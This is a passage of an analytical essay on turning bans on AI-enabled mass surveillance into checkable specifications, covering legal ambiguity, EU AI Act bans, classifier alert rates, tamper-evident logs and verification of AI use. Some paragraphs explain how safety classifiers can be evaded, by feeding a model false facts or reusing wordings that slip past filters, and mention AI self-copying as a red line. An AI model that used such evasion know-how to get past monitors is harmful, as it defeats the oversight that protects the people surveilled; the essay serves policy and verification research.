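Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, has argued that a lawyer could read "tracking" and "monitoring" as requiring observation over time. A single request for everyone who went to a certain mosque and booked a trip to New York might then fall outside the clause. Two specifications show the difference:

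- Broad: no query returns the location of an identifiable American.
- Narrow: no two queries on different days return the location of the same identifiable American.

The request about the mosque breaks the first version and satisfies the second. The narrow version also captures observation over time poorly, because one database query can return a year of someone's movements. A better rule would count the days the returned records cover.

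"Identifiable" has a similar range of meanings. It could mean that the file contains names, which a program can easily check, but this would exclude files in which a broker has replaced the names with code numbers. It could also mean that someone could work out the names with the help of other data. Almost any detailed location file would then qualify, because de Montjoye's result suggests that a few location points are enough to single out most people. To make this broader meaning checkable, the drafters could specify that any file with separate location histories for individual devices counts as identifiable.

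### Encoding the same law separately

Even a law that sets a numeric limit leaves choices to whoever encodes it. Gregory Conti, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits using a car's recorded speeds. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programs issued different numbers of tickets, partly because some programmers punished every violation and others tolerated small ones. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the recordings came from a commute of about an hour, and the programmers also had to decide how to treat consecutive readings above the limit. If a car records its speed every second and stays over the limit for ten minutes, a program could issue one ticket or 600. All but one of the programmers said they would not drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the exception wanted a secret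 exemption.

Legal training doesn't remove the problem. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into a formal logic. Between 0% and 10% of their terms matched exactly, and none of their rules did. When different wordings with the same meaning counted as matches, about half the terms matched, but only 3% of the rules did. In a second phase, the coders met to agree on terms before translating different sections of the Act. On average, 58% of terms then matched exactly, but only 1% of rules did.

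Some of these differences are harmless, since two formulas can look different and give the same verdict on every case. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) therefore compares verdicts. Nine language models each turned ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions joined by operators such as "and" and "or". A solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, then found any combinations of facts on which two trees disagreed. Of the 304 pairs that shared enough structure to compare, about half disagreed on at least one combination. Pairs that shared more structure did not reliably agree more.

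One case came from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. A company's software infers people's race from their faces, and the company sells it to police. An exception in the Act mentions both "lawfully acquired" datasets and law enforcement. Four models treated police use as a separate exception and would allow the software, while four others also required the data to have been lawfully acquired and would ban the software. The European Commission and civil-society groups also read this exception differently.

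Disagreement doesn't always mean that a law is unclear. In a case on unfair contract terms, one model had joined two conditions with "and" where the law needed "or". Two models also shared a different misreading of the same provision, so comparing their trees couldn't reveal it. In the Australian experiment, a comparison with the correct encoding would have been difficult because only courts can give an authoritative interpretation, and they interpret only the provisions that someone disputes before them.

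### Measuring disagreement

Drafters can test a clause by asking several people to apply it to the same cases. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a score for this. If x is the average verdict on a case, with 1 for "permitted" and 0 for "prohibited", the disagreement is

4x(1 − x).

The score is 0 if all readers agree and 1 if they split evenly. If 27 of 30 readers say the clause permits a use, their share x is 0.9 and the score is 0.36. The ambiguity of the clause is its average score over all the cases. This average is meaningful only for comparing clauses tested on the same cases with similar readers.

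Dong and colleagues tried this with 20 university speech policies and 20 real controversies, and 30 Americans from across the political spectrum judged each policy. When a language model simulated the readers, the resulting ranking of the policies correlated moderately with the human one (0.48). Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. A test designed to expose this weakness included policies that sounded vague but that simulated readers agreed on how to apply, and others that sounded concrete but divided them. Models that rated the wording directly ranked these policies in almost the reverse of the correct order. A surveillance clause should therefore be tried on cases, because people can disagree about how to apply language that sounds precise.

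In four public online discussions, Dong and colleagues found no sign that vague wording helps opponents reach agreement, though this is a common defence of it. More ambiguous proposals did not win more support from both camps. Negotiations between a company and a government may work differently, since each side can sign the same words and expect its own reading to prevail.

Rules written for AI models produce similar disagreements. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Five open models judged whether 1,000 conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half the conversations.

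Rewording a rule can reduce disagreement about how it applies. He et al. had a single model apply rules under 12 approaches to interpretation, such as reading them narrowly or broadly. A rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty had a disagreement score of 0.265, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the rule said instead that responses must not "promote or condone" these things, the score fell to 0.027. The rewording changed the rule's meaning substantially, although most of the people who compared the two versions thought it didn't. A soup recipe, for example, arguably breaks the first rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it clearly satisfies the second. The new wording replaced a duty with a prohibition, which is easier to check but requires less of the model.

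Percentages of agreement can also mislead. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time on requests chosen to force a choice between values. The three had a kappa of 0.42. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

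κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people judged 60 answers against the same document and had seemingly low kappas, which the researchers attributed to most of the answers being compliant.

This matters for bans because violations are usually rare. Suppose two reviewers each reject 5 of the same 100 uses, but only one use is rejected by both. They agree on 92 of the 100 uses but on only one of the nine that either rejected, and κ is about 0.16.

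### Social scoring in the AI Act

Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and the Commission has issued guidelines on it. One of its bans covers social scoring, which is also among OpenAI's examples of automated decisions it rules out. The ban applies to scores based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics that lead to certain kinds of bad treatment. Its terms divide roughly like this:

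| Term | What a system could record | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| evaluating or classifying people | each score and whom it describes | whether a warning flag counts as an evaluation |
| over "a certain period of time" | the dates of the data | how long is enough |
| "social behaviour" or personal characteristics | the data fields used | which fields count |
| "detrimental or unfavourable treatment" | refusals, delays and inspections | whether an inspection is detrimental, and whether the score led to it |
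| in "unrelated" social contexts | where the data came from and where someone used the score | whether those contexts are related |
| "unjustified or disproportionate" | the behaviour and the penalty | the comparison between them |

Either kind of treatment in the last two rows is enough. The ban on carrying data into unrelated contexts closely resembles Nissenbaum's theory. Labels could trace a social media post into a score and then into a decision on housing benefit, but they couldn't show that social media and housing benefit are unrelated contexts.

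The Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud from apparently irrelevant facts, such as a spouse's nationality or having an internet connection. A drafter could turn such examples into a list of forbidden combinations of data and purpose for a monitor to check. Someone would still have to decide whether to forbid combinations not on the list, and a developer might argue that anything that helps predict fraud is relevant to it.

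### Live face recognition

Article 5 also bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. A typical system compares faces on street cameras with a watchlist. Police may still use such a system if national law allows it and the use is strictly necessary to search for certain victims or missing people, prevent certain serious threats, or find suspects in listed crimes.

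| Term | What a system could record | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "real-time" | the time between filming and matching | which delay is "significant" |
| publicly accessible space | each camera's location | doubtful places, such as a half-closed site |
| a listed crime punishable by at least four years | the offence and its maximum sentence | whether the person is really a suspect |
| "specific, substantial and imminent threat" | the threat that police declare | whether it meets the description |
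| "strictly necessary" | other methods that police tried | whether those methods were enough |
| prior authorization | the decision, its time, area and target | whether the authority should have granted it |

According to the guidelines, a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place, if not sooner. A log can show a delay of 40 seconds, but the person is more likely to have left in that time if the camera covers a station entrance than if it covers a concert. The definition matters because identification after a significant delay falls under different, looser rules. A national law could make this part checkable by treating any match within, say, 24 hours as real-time.

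In an urgent case, police may start using the system without authorization if they request it within 24 hours. A monitor can switch the system off if they miss the deadline, but it can't send the request for them, so it can limit a violation without preventing it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, mainly to delay and simplify other obligations. The proposal left both these bans unchanged.

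### Replacing a judgement with a document

The authorization requirement is an example of the usual way to make a vague condition checkable. Suppose a contract allows an office to look someone up only on "reasonable suspicion". No log can show whether a suspicion is reasonable. The drafters can instead require a signed order that names the person:

for every person p: □ ( lookup(p) → ◆ order(p) ).

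A rule that requires a signed order for lookups has the same form as the rule on authorizing targets, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking any lookup without one. Whoever signs the order now has to judge what is reasonable.

The order's required contents matter as much as its existence. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The law allowed such orders for records "relevant" to an authorized investigation, and the court had accepted that everyone's records were relevant. A monitor that checked only for a valid court order would have allowed the whole programme, while one that also required the order to name each person would have blocked nearly all of it.

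An official who signs everything produces valid orders, just as the officer at the window produces valid approvals. Moving the judgement to the orders still has advantages. There are fewer orders than queries, each is signed by a named person who is responsible for it, and the signer can belong to a different organization from the analyst. Reviewers can also sample the orders. If 10% of a large set are unjustified, a random sample of 50 has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. To recognize it, the reviewers need written reasons and the independence to disagree with the signer.

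### Provable red lines

Some researchers prefer bans that don't need such repairs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and others have argued that red lines for AI should be well defined and that violations should be automatically detectable. Russell also wants developers to show before release that their systems will not cross these lines. His examples of red lines include AI systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or helping people make biological weapons.

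These bans also have borderline cases. An agent might start a second copy of the same model through an ordinary paid service to split up its work, and someone would have to decide whether it had copied itself and whether its user's general instructions allowed it to. A list of approved ways to start a copy would settle most such cases, because the acts take place on computers that can record them. "Mass surveillance" is harder to define with a list because it depends on what people do with the answers.

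In 2024 Russell, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out a programme for "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a mathematical model W of the system's surroundings, a specification S of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves of the AI system A that

every run of A in W satisfies S.

A weaker version proves that violations are sufficiently unlikely. Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that a proof holds only for its model and specification, and that nobody can model people, societies or living bodies accurately enough. In the phone-location office, for example, W might leave out the analyst who uploads purchased data.

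Supporters accept that the guarantee holds only relative to the model, but point out that a proof at least requires people to write down their assumptions. They can also make W cautious by including everything that might plausibly happen, and have the system switch to a safe mode when observations no longer fit W. These measures would help with an unexpected file format or a failed sensor, but not with a bad definition of surveillance, because observations can't contradict a definition.

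Another reply puts the burden of proof on developers. Russell argues that they should not release a system unless they can show that it respects a red line, just as an aircraft maker may not sell a plane it can't show to be safe. This argument is persuasive for a ban on self-copying, which concerns what the system does, but less so for a ban on surveillance, because the same answer can help one user plan an evacuation and another monitor a protest. A developer could meet the burden only by withholding the data or the capability from both users.

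AI can reduce the work of writing proofs, as Naumann's use of a coding agent showed, but somebody still has to decide what to prove. Vernie and Grabmair's method could help with that decision. Several teams could encode a ban separately, and a solver could find the cases on which their versions disagree. The parties would then settle those cases before signing, though they would still miss any case that every team got wrong in the same way.

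## What the checker can see

A specification that everyone reads the same way still applies only to events that someone has recorded. The same model leaves very different records depending on where it runs. Suppose the office with the phone-location table can get its AI agent in one of four ways:

| Setting | What the developer sees | What the customer sees | What an outside auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
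| developer's cloud, logs kept | requests, replies and tool calls that pass through the cloud | the same, plus its own files and databases | whatever the other two hand over |
| developer's cloud, no logs kept | each request as it passes, then at most an alert | the same as above, if it keeps its own records | alerts and the customer's records |
| isolated classified network | nothing, unless its own cleared staff work inside | everything | nothing without clearance and permission |
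| customer's own hardware | nothing | everything, and it can switch logging off | nothing unless the customer agrees |

In both clouds, the developer cannot see what happens to an output after it reaches the customer's machines. A classified network may keep file logs that track the output further, but only the customer controls them. If the system runs on the customer's own hardware, the customer decides whether any record exists. Outputs can also pass to people who are not allowed to use the system. Laperruque asks whether the intelligence agencies excluded by OpenAI's added terms could have other Department units run tasks for them. If they did, the log would contain an ordinary request from a permitted unit.

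### With and without logs

By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, replies and classifier results from its API for up to 30 days to detect abuse. This is just long enough to audit a cap of 1,000 people in any 30 days, but a yearly cap would need a separate running count. OpenAI can exclude approved customers' content from these logs. A classifier can still check each request as it comes in, but nobody can re-examine the request later or count it together with earlier ones. Anthropic requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days' retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

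Anthropic had far less access to its models on the Department's systems. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin's August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Claude Gov, the version for national security users. A safeguard gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything. Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts or their scores, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after deployment. The ruling calls Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

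These facts helped Anthropic in court, because the government had argued that the company might sabotage its models through a back door. They also mean that Anthropic could not have used its own systems to tell whether the Department was breaking the surveillance ban. Google employees raised the same problem in an April 2026 letter to their chief executive. According to The Next Web, they wanted Google to refuse all classified work, since harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

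### OpenAI's claim to verify

OpenAI's agreement also covers classified environments, and a model can run in a cloud whose logs its developer can't read. The agreement is different because OpenAI runs the classifiers itself and has cleared staff involved. If those staff can read both the alerts and the requests behind them, OpenAI sees much more than Anthropic did.

OpenAI has not published enough to establish what its safeguards can detect. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not explained what its "safety stack" contains, or how its experts could oversee a department with over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that, days after the deal was announced, OpenAI's head of US national security policy said the terms of the safeguards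 "are still being negotiated".

Even with full access to the text, a checker would lack facts on which the red lines depend. In a leaked memo that The Decoder quotes, Amodei argued that a model has no information about whether the data it analyses comes from Americans, how someone obtained it, or whether a human is in the loop. He wrote that users can often get past a refusal by giving the model false information about the data. Amodei runs a rival company, and his estimate that such safeguards are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" is only an impression. But his argument about missing facts is sound, and it applies equally to a classifier that reads the same text.

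OpenAI argues more convincingly that a cloud-only agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is close to a proof for weapons that have to work without a data link. But a connected drone could send images to a model in the cloud and act on the replies, and this traffic might look like ordinary image analysis.

Classifiers can also block a request before any harm occurs, while a contractor who sues over a breach may wait months or years. For this reason, Tillipman suggests in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. The published terms don't settle what happens if the stack blocks a use that the "all lawful purposes" clause permits. Tillipman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

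OpenAI can therefore reasonably claim to detect some violations. The claim to "verify that these red lines are not crossed" is too strong, because the evidence can't rule out violations that the classifiers miss or that depend on facts outside the text.

### What an alert is worth

A classifier only estimates how closely a query resembles a violation, and when violations are rare, most of its alerts are false. How much work this makes for reviewers depends on how heavily people use the system. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system handles 10 million queries a day, of which 100 are violations, and that its classifier detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

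| | Queries | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| violations | 100 | 95 |
| permitted uses | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 flags an actual violation, and five violations a day raise no alert. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 105 people working eight hours a day.

Actual military use may be lighter. According to a Department statement that Fudan University summarizes, more than 1.3 million people used the Department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, or a few hundred thousand a day. With 300,000 queries a day and the same rates, reviewers would face about 300 false alarms and three real ones, which three or four people could handle.

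Reviewers can also group alerts by user. If a million users each make ten permitted queries a day and false alarms occur at random, one user among all of them will get three in a day only about once every eight days. Three alerts for one person would then be a strong lead. In practice, false alarms cluster on some users, because an analyst who tracks foreign terrorists all day will keep making queries that resemble forbidden ones. A reviewer would learn which analysts do such work and could look for changes in their behaviour.

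Classifiers also deter people from making forbidden queries. An analyst who makes three such queries has a 1 in 8,000 chance of triggering no alert, if the classifier's errors are independent. But someone who finds a wording that gets through can reuse it, so the deterrent works best on people who don't know the classifier's weaknesses. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that for some models no filter that uses much less computation than the model itself can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

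### Proving that a check took place

OpenAI's promise to verify "independently" means that it does not have to rely on the Department's word, but everyone else still has to trust OpenAI. Three technologies could let an outsider confirm the result of a check without reading the data.

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function H, which turns any record into a short string. Changing the record changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find two records with the same string. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

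hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

If the office sends the auditor the last hash of each day, it can't later delete event 4, the phone-location query, without detection, because every hash from h₄ onwards would change. This technology is mature, and web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent website certificates. But the auditor can't tell from the hashes if event 4 was never logged.

Attested hardware shows which program performed a check. A chip with a built-in secret key computes the hash of the program it has loaded and signs that hash. The auditor compares it with the hash of the agreed checking program. The program can then read the secret log inside a sealed part of the chip and release only its verdict. Cloud providers already sell this service. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker, which is a serious problem if the customer is a government that could tamper with the chip.

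A zero-knowledge proof requires no trusted chip. The office publishes the hash h of its log and then proves this statement:

there is a log L such that H(L) = h and check(L) = pass.

The auditor learns that the statement is true and nothing else about L. Without naming anyone, an agency could prove that it profiled at most 1,000 people, which would answer one of its objections to a shared ledger. Such proofs are practical for simple computations such as counts. Proving that a large AI classifier ran correctly on every query takes far more computing than running the classifier, so attested hardware is more realistic for that task.

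### Recording everything that enters and leaves

All three technologies start from a log that could be incomplete. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device to close this gap for a whole data centre. It would work in three steps:

1. Taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world compute a hash of each message. The auditor receives only the hashes.
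2. The operator stores the messages.
3. The auditor picks hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching messages to a secure facility that checks them without showing them to the auditor.

If the operator has misreported a fraction p of the messages, k random picks will expose this with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

When p is 0.1%, 3,200 picks give a 96% chance of detection, regardless of traffic volume. Random picks are much worse at finding rare violations in honest records. In the example with 100 violations among 10 million queries, 3,200 picks would have only a 3% chance of including a violation, and a 95% chance would take about 300,000 picks. The auditor would do better to prove that a classifier ran on all the traffic and then sample its alerts.

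An operator might try to send out results secretly through the timing of messages or unused parts of their headers, so the device also rewrites both. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because optical splitters let the operator watch everything the auditor receives. Cankaya and colleagues leave several problems to others, including hidden cables, undeclared data centres and how to judge whether a message complies with the rules. The device exists only as a design, and they estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

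### Six layers of verification

The fullest survey of such methods comes from a team led by researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. An inspector has to establish that the declared uses of AI chips comply and that there are no undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

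| Layer | How it works | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| security features in AI chips | chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | some versions are common, but none is yet secure enough against a determined state |
| network taps | devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | needs suitable taps and methods of analysis |
| analog sensors | power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | unsolved technical problems |
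| whistleblower programmes | staff report violations | ready now, effectiveness unclear |
| interviews with staff | inspectors look for inconsistencies | has precedents, but people can lie |
| national intelligence | agencies gather their own evidence | in use, but outsiders can't easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues conclude that each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but that people could probably get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially.

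The technical layers take the technical rule as given. An inspector might confirm that a model scores below some number on a risk test, but deciding whether that number serves the policy is a separate task. "No mass surveillance" would have to become a measurable rule before any of these layers could help. The survey also covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. An office could search a purchased file of phone locations with far less computing power, so inspectors with these tools might never notice the search.

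For a surveillance ban, the three layers that rely on people may be more useful than the technical ones. Staff can know why an analyst wanted 500 people's routines and where the list went afterwards, but chips and cables don't reliably record either. For example, a leak revealed the secret order for Verizon's call records. But leaks are rare and leakers can be punished, so the absence of a leak is weak evidence that an agency complied.

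### Monitoring as surveillance

Reading everyone's queries to prevent surveillance is itself surveillance. A company's prompts may contain patients' records or business plans, and a police force's prompts contain suspects' names. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and centralize power.

Some newer designs try to limit what the monitor learns. Axios reports that OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, which would send the company a narrow safety signal without the content behind it. The system looks for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's machines or under encryption keys the customer holds, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*. The design by Cankaya and colleagues gives the auditor only hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to very large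 computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Hiding the content makes alerts harder to act on, because most are false. If fewer than one in 100 is real, an alert alone can't justify an accusation, and someone has to read the query. When the customer holds the keys, reading it requires the customer's cooperation, and a government that was breaking the ban would have good reason to refuse.

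A contract could instead let cleared reviewers open only flagged queries, which would leave 99.9% of queries unread in the illustrative system. A tamper-evident log could record the reviewers' actions, so that an auditor could catch a reviewer who browsed out of curiosity. The objection is also weaker for officials than for private customers, because an official searching other people's records for the government has less claim to privacy than a patient asking a chatbot about an illness.

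## "No mass domestic surveillance" written as a specification

The model policy whose Standard 1 limits AI in weapons also has a Standard 2 on surveillance, which comes closer to a checkable rule than the contract language OpenAI published. Alex Turner, who wrote the policy, was a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who resigned after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini models for any lawful purpose, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published under the name turntrout, Turner writes that he offered Google 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules as an alternative, and that Google's chief scientist did not champion them.

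### Standard 2

Standard 2 bars government customers from using a company's AI to produce "individualized profiles, threat assessments, risk scores, or predictive judgments" from bulk data about people who are not already subjects of an investigation. To make someone a subject, officials need facts about that particular person that give a reasonable basis for scrutiny. Three of the policy's definitions matter most:

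- Acquisition is any process by which data about people enters a system where the company's AI processes it, whether or not the agency calls this "collection".
- Bulk data is any dataset with information about "a substantial number of persons", including data that an agency bought from a broker.
- An individualized output identifies specific people or makes them identifiable. A list of identified people counts, even if it came from a statistical method applied to everyone alike.

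Standard 2 depends on the size of the dataset, not on how many people the agency profiles, so a single profile breaks the ban if the AI drew it from a file on a million people. This fits Amodei's worry about scattered records.

Stricter rules protect US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and everyone else on US soil. Analysing any of these people requires legal process specific to that person, issued or approved by a federal judge with life tenure or a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. An authorization for a whole class of people or a whole dataset is not enough, even if it lists every name. The protections belong to the person, so they also cover Americans whose messages an agency collected while spying on foreigners.

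AI output from bulk data cannot be the grounds for suspecting someone, wherever they are. A human has to establish a factual basis for the suspicion from sources independent of the output that first drew attention to the person. Religion, ethnicity or political expression alone is not sufficient grounds either. Standard 2 exempts aggregate research, as well as government data analysis that is open, publicly acknowledged and not for intelligence purposes.

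### From the standard to a formula

Let output(o, p) be the event in which the system releases an output o about a protected person p. Let order(w, p) be the event in which a judge on an agreed list signs a court order w that names p. A first attempt at the ban for people in the United States is

for every o and p: □ ( output(o, p) → for some w: ◆ order(w, p) ).

This has the same form as the rule on authorizing targets, but it is far too strict, because the system could not mention the president without a court order. The next version covers only outputs that derive from bulk data. It also requires the court order to be still in force, with end(w) for its expiry or withdrawal:

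for every o and p: □ ( output(o, p) and bulk(o) → for some w: ( ¬end(w) S order(w, p) ) ).

Labels can determine bulk(o) if every dataset gets a label on entering the system and every output inherits the labels of whatever went into it. But "a substantial number" needs a figure. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes a 2024 federal policy on purchased data that also refers to a "substantial" volume of Americans' information and lets each agency decide what that means. With a threshold of, say, 1,000 people,

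bulk(o) is true if some dataset d in sources(o) has people(d) ≥ 1,000.

An agency could avoid the threshold by splitting a file on 400,000 phones into 401 smaller ones. To prevent this, each piece has to keep the original file's count. The drafters could also require adding up the counts for all files from one supplier, in case someone splits a file before uploading it.

The drafters must also decide whether training data counts as a source. A language model learns from text about millions of people, so if that text counted, every output would derive from bulk data. If no training data counted, an agency could evade the prohibition by training the model further on a data broker's file and then asking it about the people in the file. The drafters could exclude the developer's original training data and include any data the customer adds.

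The last part concerns the grounds for the court order:

clean(w) is true if, for every ground g of w, sources(g) contains no output o′ about a person with bulk(o′).

The whole specification is then

for every o and p: □ ( output(o, p) and bulk(o) → for some w: ( ¬end(w) S order(w, p) ) and clean(w) ).

Its parts call for different tools:

| Part | Kind of rule | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| a court order naming p comes before the output and is still in force | ordering rule | a monitor with a list of current orders |
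| the output derives from bulk data | data-flow rule | labels on datasets and outputs |
| the grounds do not derive from a bulk-data output | data-flow rule | labels on the evidence |
| the dataset covers at least 1,000 people | count | a tally of different people |
| the output is about p | human-judged term | a person, or a substitute such as a list of names |
| the grounds are true and sufficient | human-judged term | the judge, and later reviewers |

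An auditor who applied the formula to one week's log would reach these verdicts:

| Event | Day | Act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | agency uploads a broker's file on 400,000 phones | |
| 2 | Tuesday | judge signs an order naming Ann, based on a witness statement | |
| 3 | Wednesday | system reports Ann's movements | permitted |
| 4 | Thursday | system reports that Bob often travels with Ann | violation: no order names Bob |
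| 5 | Friday | judge signs an order naming Bob, based on event 4 | |
| 6 | Saturday | system reports Bob's movements | violation: the grounds came from event 4 |

Once the agency has merged the logs of all its runs, the formula is a safety property, because a later court order cannot undo either violation. A halting monitor can enforce it by blocking outputs if the people each output is about have already been identified.

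The rule on grounds tracks what went into the evidence, but not why officials looked for it. Suppose that after event 4 an officer finds a toll-booth photograph of Ann and Bob in one car and shows the judge only that. Event 6 would pass because the photograph has no bulk-data label, even though the officer would never have searched for it without the AI's report. Investigators call this substitution "parallel construction". Standard 2 lets an AI output prompt the initial attention, so it seems to allow the substitution, although event 4 would still be a violation. A stricter rule, closer to noninterference, would taint almost everything the officers did after reading the report.

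### What the log must record

A checker would need at least these fields:

| Record | Fields |
|---|---|
| dataset | supplier, date of entry, number of different people, original file if this is a piece of one |
| output | time, user, agency, sources, people it is about and their legal status, number of people behind each statistic |
| court order | court, judge, person named, start, end, grounds |
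| ground | type of evidence, who supplied it, sources |
| human decision | question, answer, reasons, who decided |

A person's legal status will often be unknown, as when an analyst has only a phone number. Treating unknown people as protected keeps the check sound, but it also blocks some permitted work on foreigners. The log need not record whether the agency bought, intercepted or was given a dataset, because the rule applies equally to all three. As long as the analysis takes place inside the system, this closes the gap that let an analyst upload purchased phone locations.

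The policy also restricts where the AI may run. Work that might involve profiling must run on the company's cloud, or on connected servers where the company can monitor and suspend use. Isolated networks may run only narrow models for tasks such as translation, and the company must first remove those models' other abilities as thoroughly as it can.

### Six cases

The verdicts under "ordinary meaning" are estimates of what most people would call mass domestic surveillance. The formula's verdicts assume that the drafters have set a minimum group size for statistics.

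| Case | Formula | Ordinary meaning | OpenAI's clause | Wittes's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing-person search under a court order | permits | permits | unclear | permits |
| disease statistics by county | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| ranking a city's residents by protest attendance | forbids | forbids | probably forbids | permits if the AI only analyses |
| who attended a Tulsa mosque and booked a trip to New York | forbids | probably forbids | disputed | permits if the AI only analyses |
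| Americans' messages gathered while targeting foreigners | forbids outputs about the Americans | disputed | probably permits | probably permits |
| statistics with one person in a cell | forbids | probably permits | permits if accidental | permits if the AI only analyses |

In the missing-person case, a judge's order names a woman whose family has reported her missing, and the agent looks for her phone in a purchased location file. The formula permits this, but OpenAI's clause, which lacks the word "mass", might not, because finding her is "deliberate tracking" of an American with purchased data. The Department could reply that the clause is qualified by the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", and those laws allow searches under a court order.

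Standard 2 has its own problem here. State judges handle many such cases and federal magistrate judges sign many ordinary search warrants, but neither group has federal life tenure. A separate exemption for named people under "individualized legal authorization" may cover these judges' orders. The formula avoids the question by relying on an agreed list of judges, which the drafters would have to write.

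County disease statistics cause no disagreement, even though producing them requires processing everyone's medical records. Splitting them by village, age and sex is more troublesome, because if one cell holds a single 84-year-old man, his neighbours can learn his diagnosis from the table. A formula that defined "about" as "containing a name" would permit this table, but Standard 2 also covers outputs that make people identifiable.

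The system can settle the matter mechanically with a minimum group size, treating any cell that describes fewer than ten people as an output about each of them. This doesn't catch every leak, because a cell of 12 people who all have the disease reveals each person's diagnosis. An analyst can also subtract one large total from another, as in the attacks on salary totals, so the checker must either keep a history of earlier tables or add noise. Few people would call one careless table mass surveillance, but an agency that requested thousands of one-person cells would be profiling people without using their names, and the formula would forbid that too.

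Ranking a city's residents by protest attendance is close to a central example of what people mean by the ban. The formula counts a separate violation for each ranked resident not covered by a court order. OpenAI's clause probably forbids the ranking even if "monitoring" requires observation over time, since observing attendance at several protests takes time. Wittes's definition would permit it if officials had already obtained the data and used the AI only for analysis. Just Security gives similar examples, such as asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement. Standard 2 covers these as "predictive judgments", whether or not the predictions are right.

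Brad Carson gives the example of a single query for people who both attended a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. The query might return only three names, so a cap of 1,000 profiles would allow it. The formula forbids it because the system had to search a large dataset to find those three people and no court order named them. Most people would probably call this mass surveillance because everyone in the dataset was searched, though some might say that three names are too few. A single query might not count as tracking or monitoring under OpenAI's clause, and Carson adds that a lawyer could use FISA's definition of "surveillance", which does not include analysing commercial data.

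The formula does not account for what an empty answer to this query reveals. If the system answers "nobody", it names no one, but the analyst still learns something about everyone who went to the mosque. Treating an empty answer as an output about all of them would fix this, but it would also stop the system from reporting that a search found nobody.

### Messages gathered while targeting foreigners

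The sharpest disagreement concerns an American who writes to a foreigner under surveillance. Under the formula, the system may summarize what the foreigner wrote but may not report on the American without a court order naming that person. The government does not regard collecting these messages as domestic surveillance, and OpenAI's clause covers only intentional surveillance. Wittes describes collection under section 702 as "targeted surveillance, though vast in scale".

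Anthropic seems to have read its own ban more narrowly than Standard 2. Its public statement supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, reports that the company agreed to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA, but refused a request involving bulk commercial data on Americans. To match Anthropic's position, a drafter would therefore need to add an exception for material collected under FISA.

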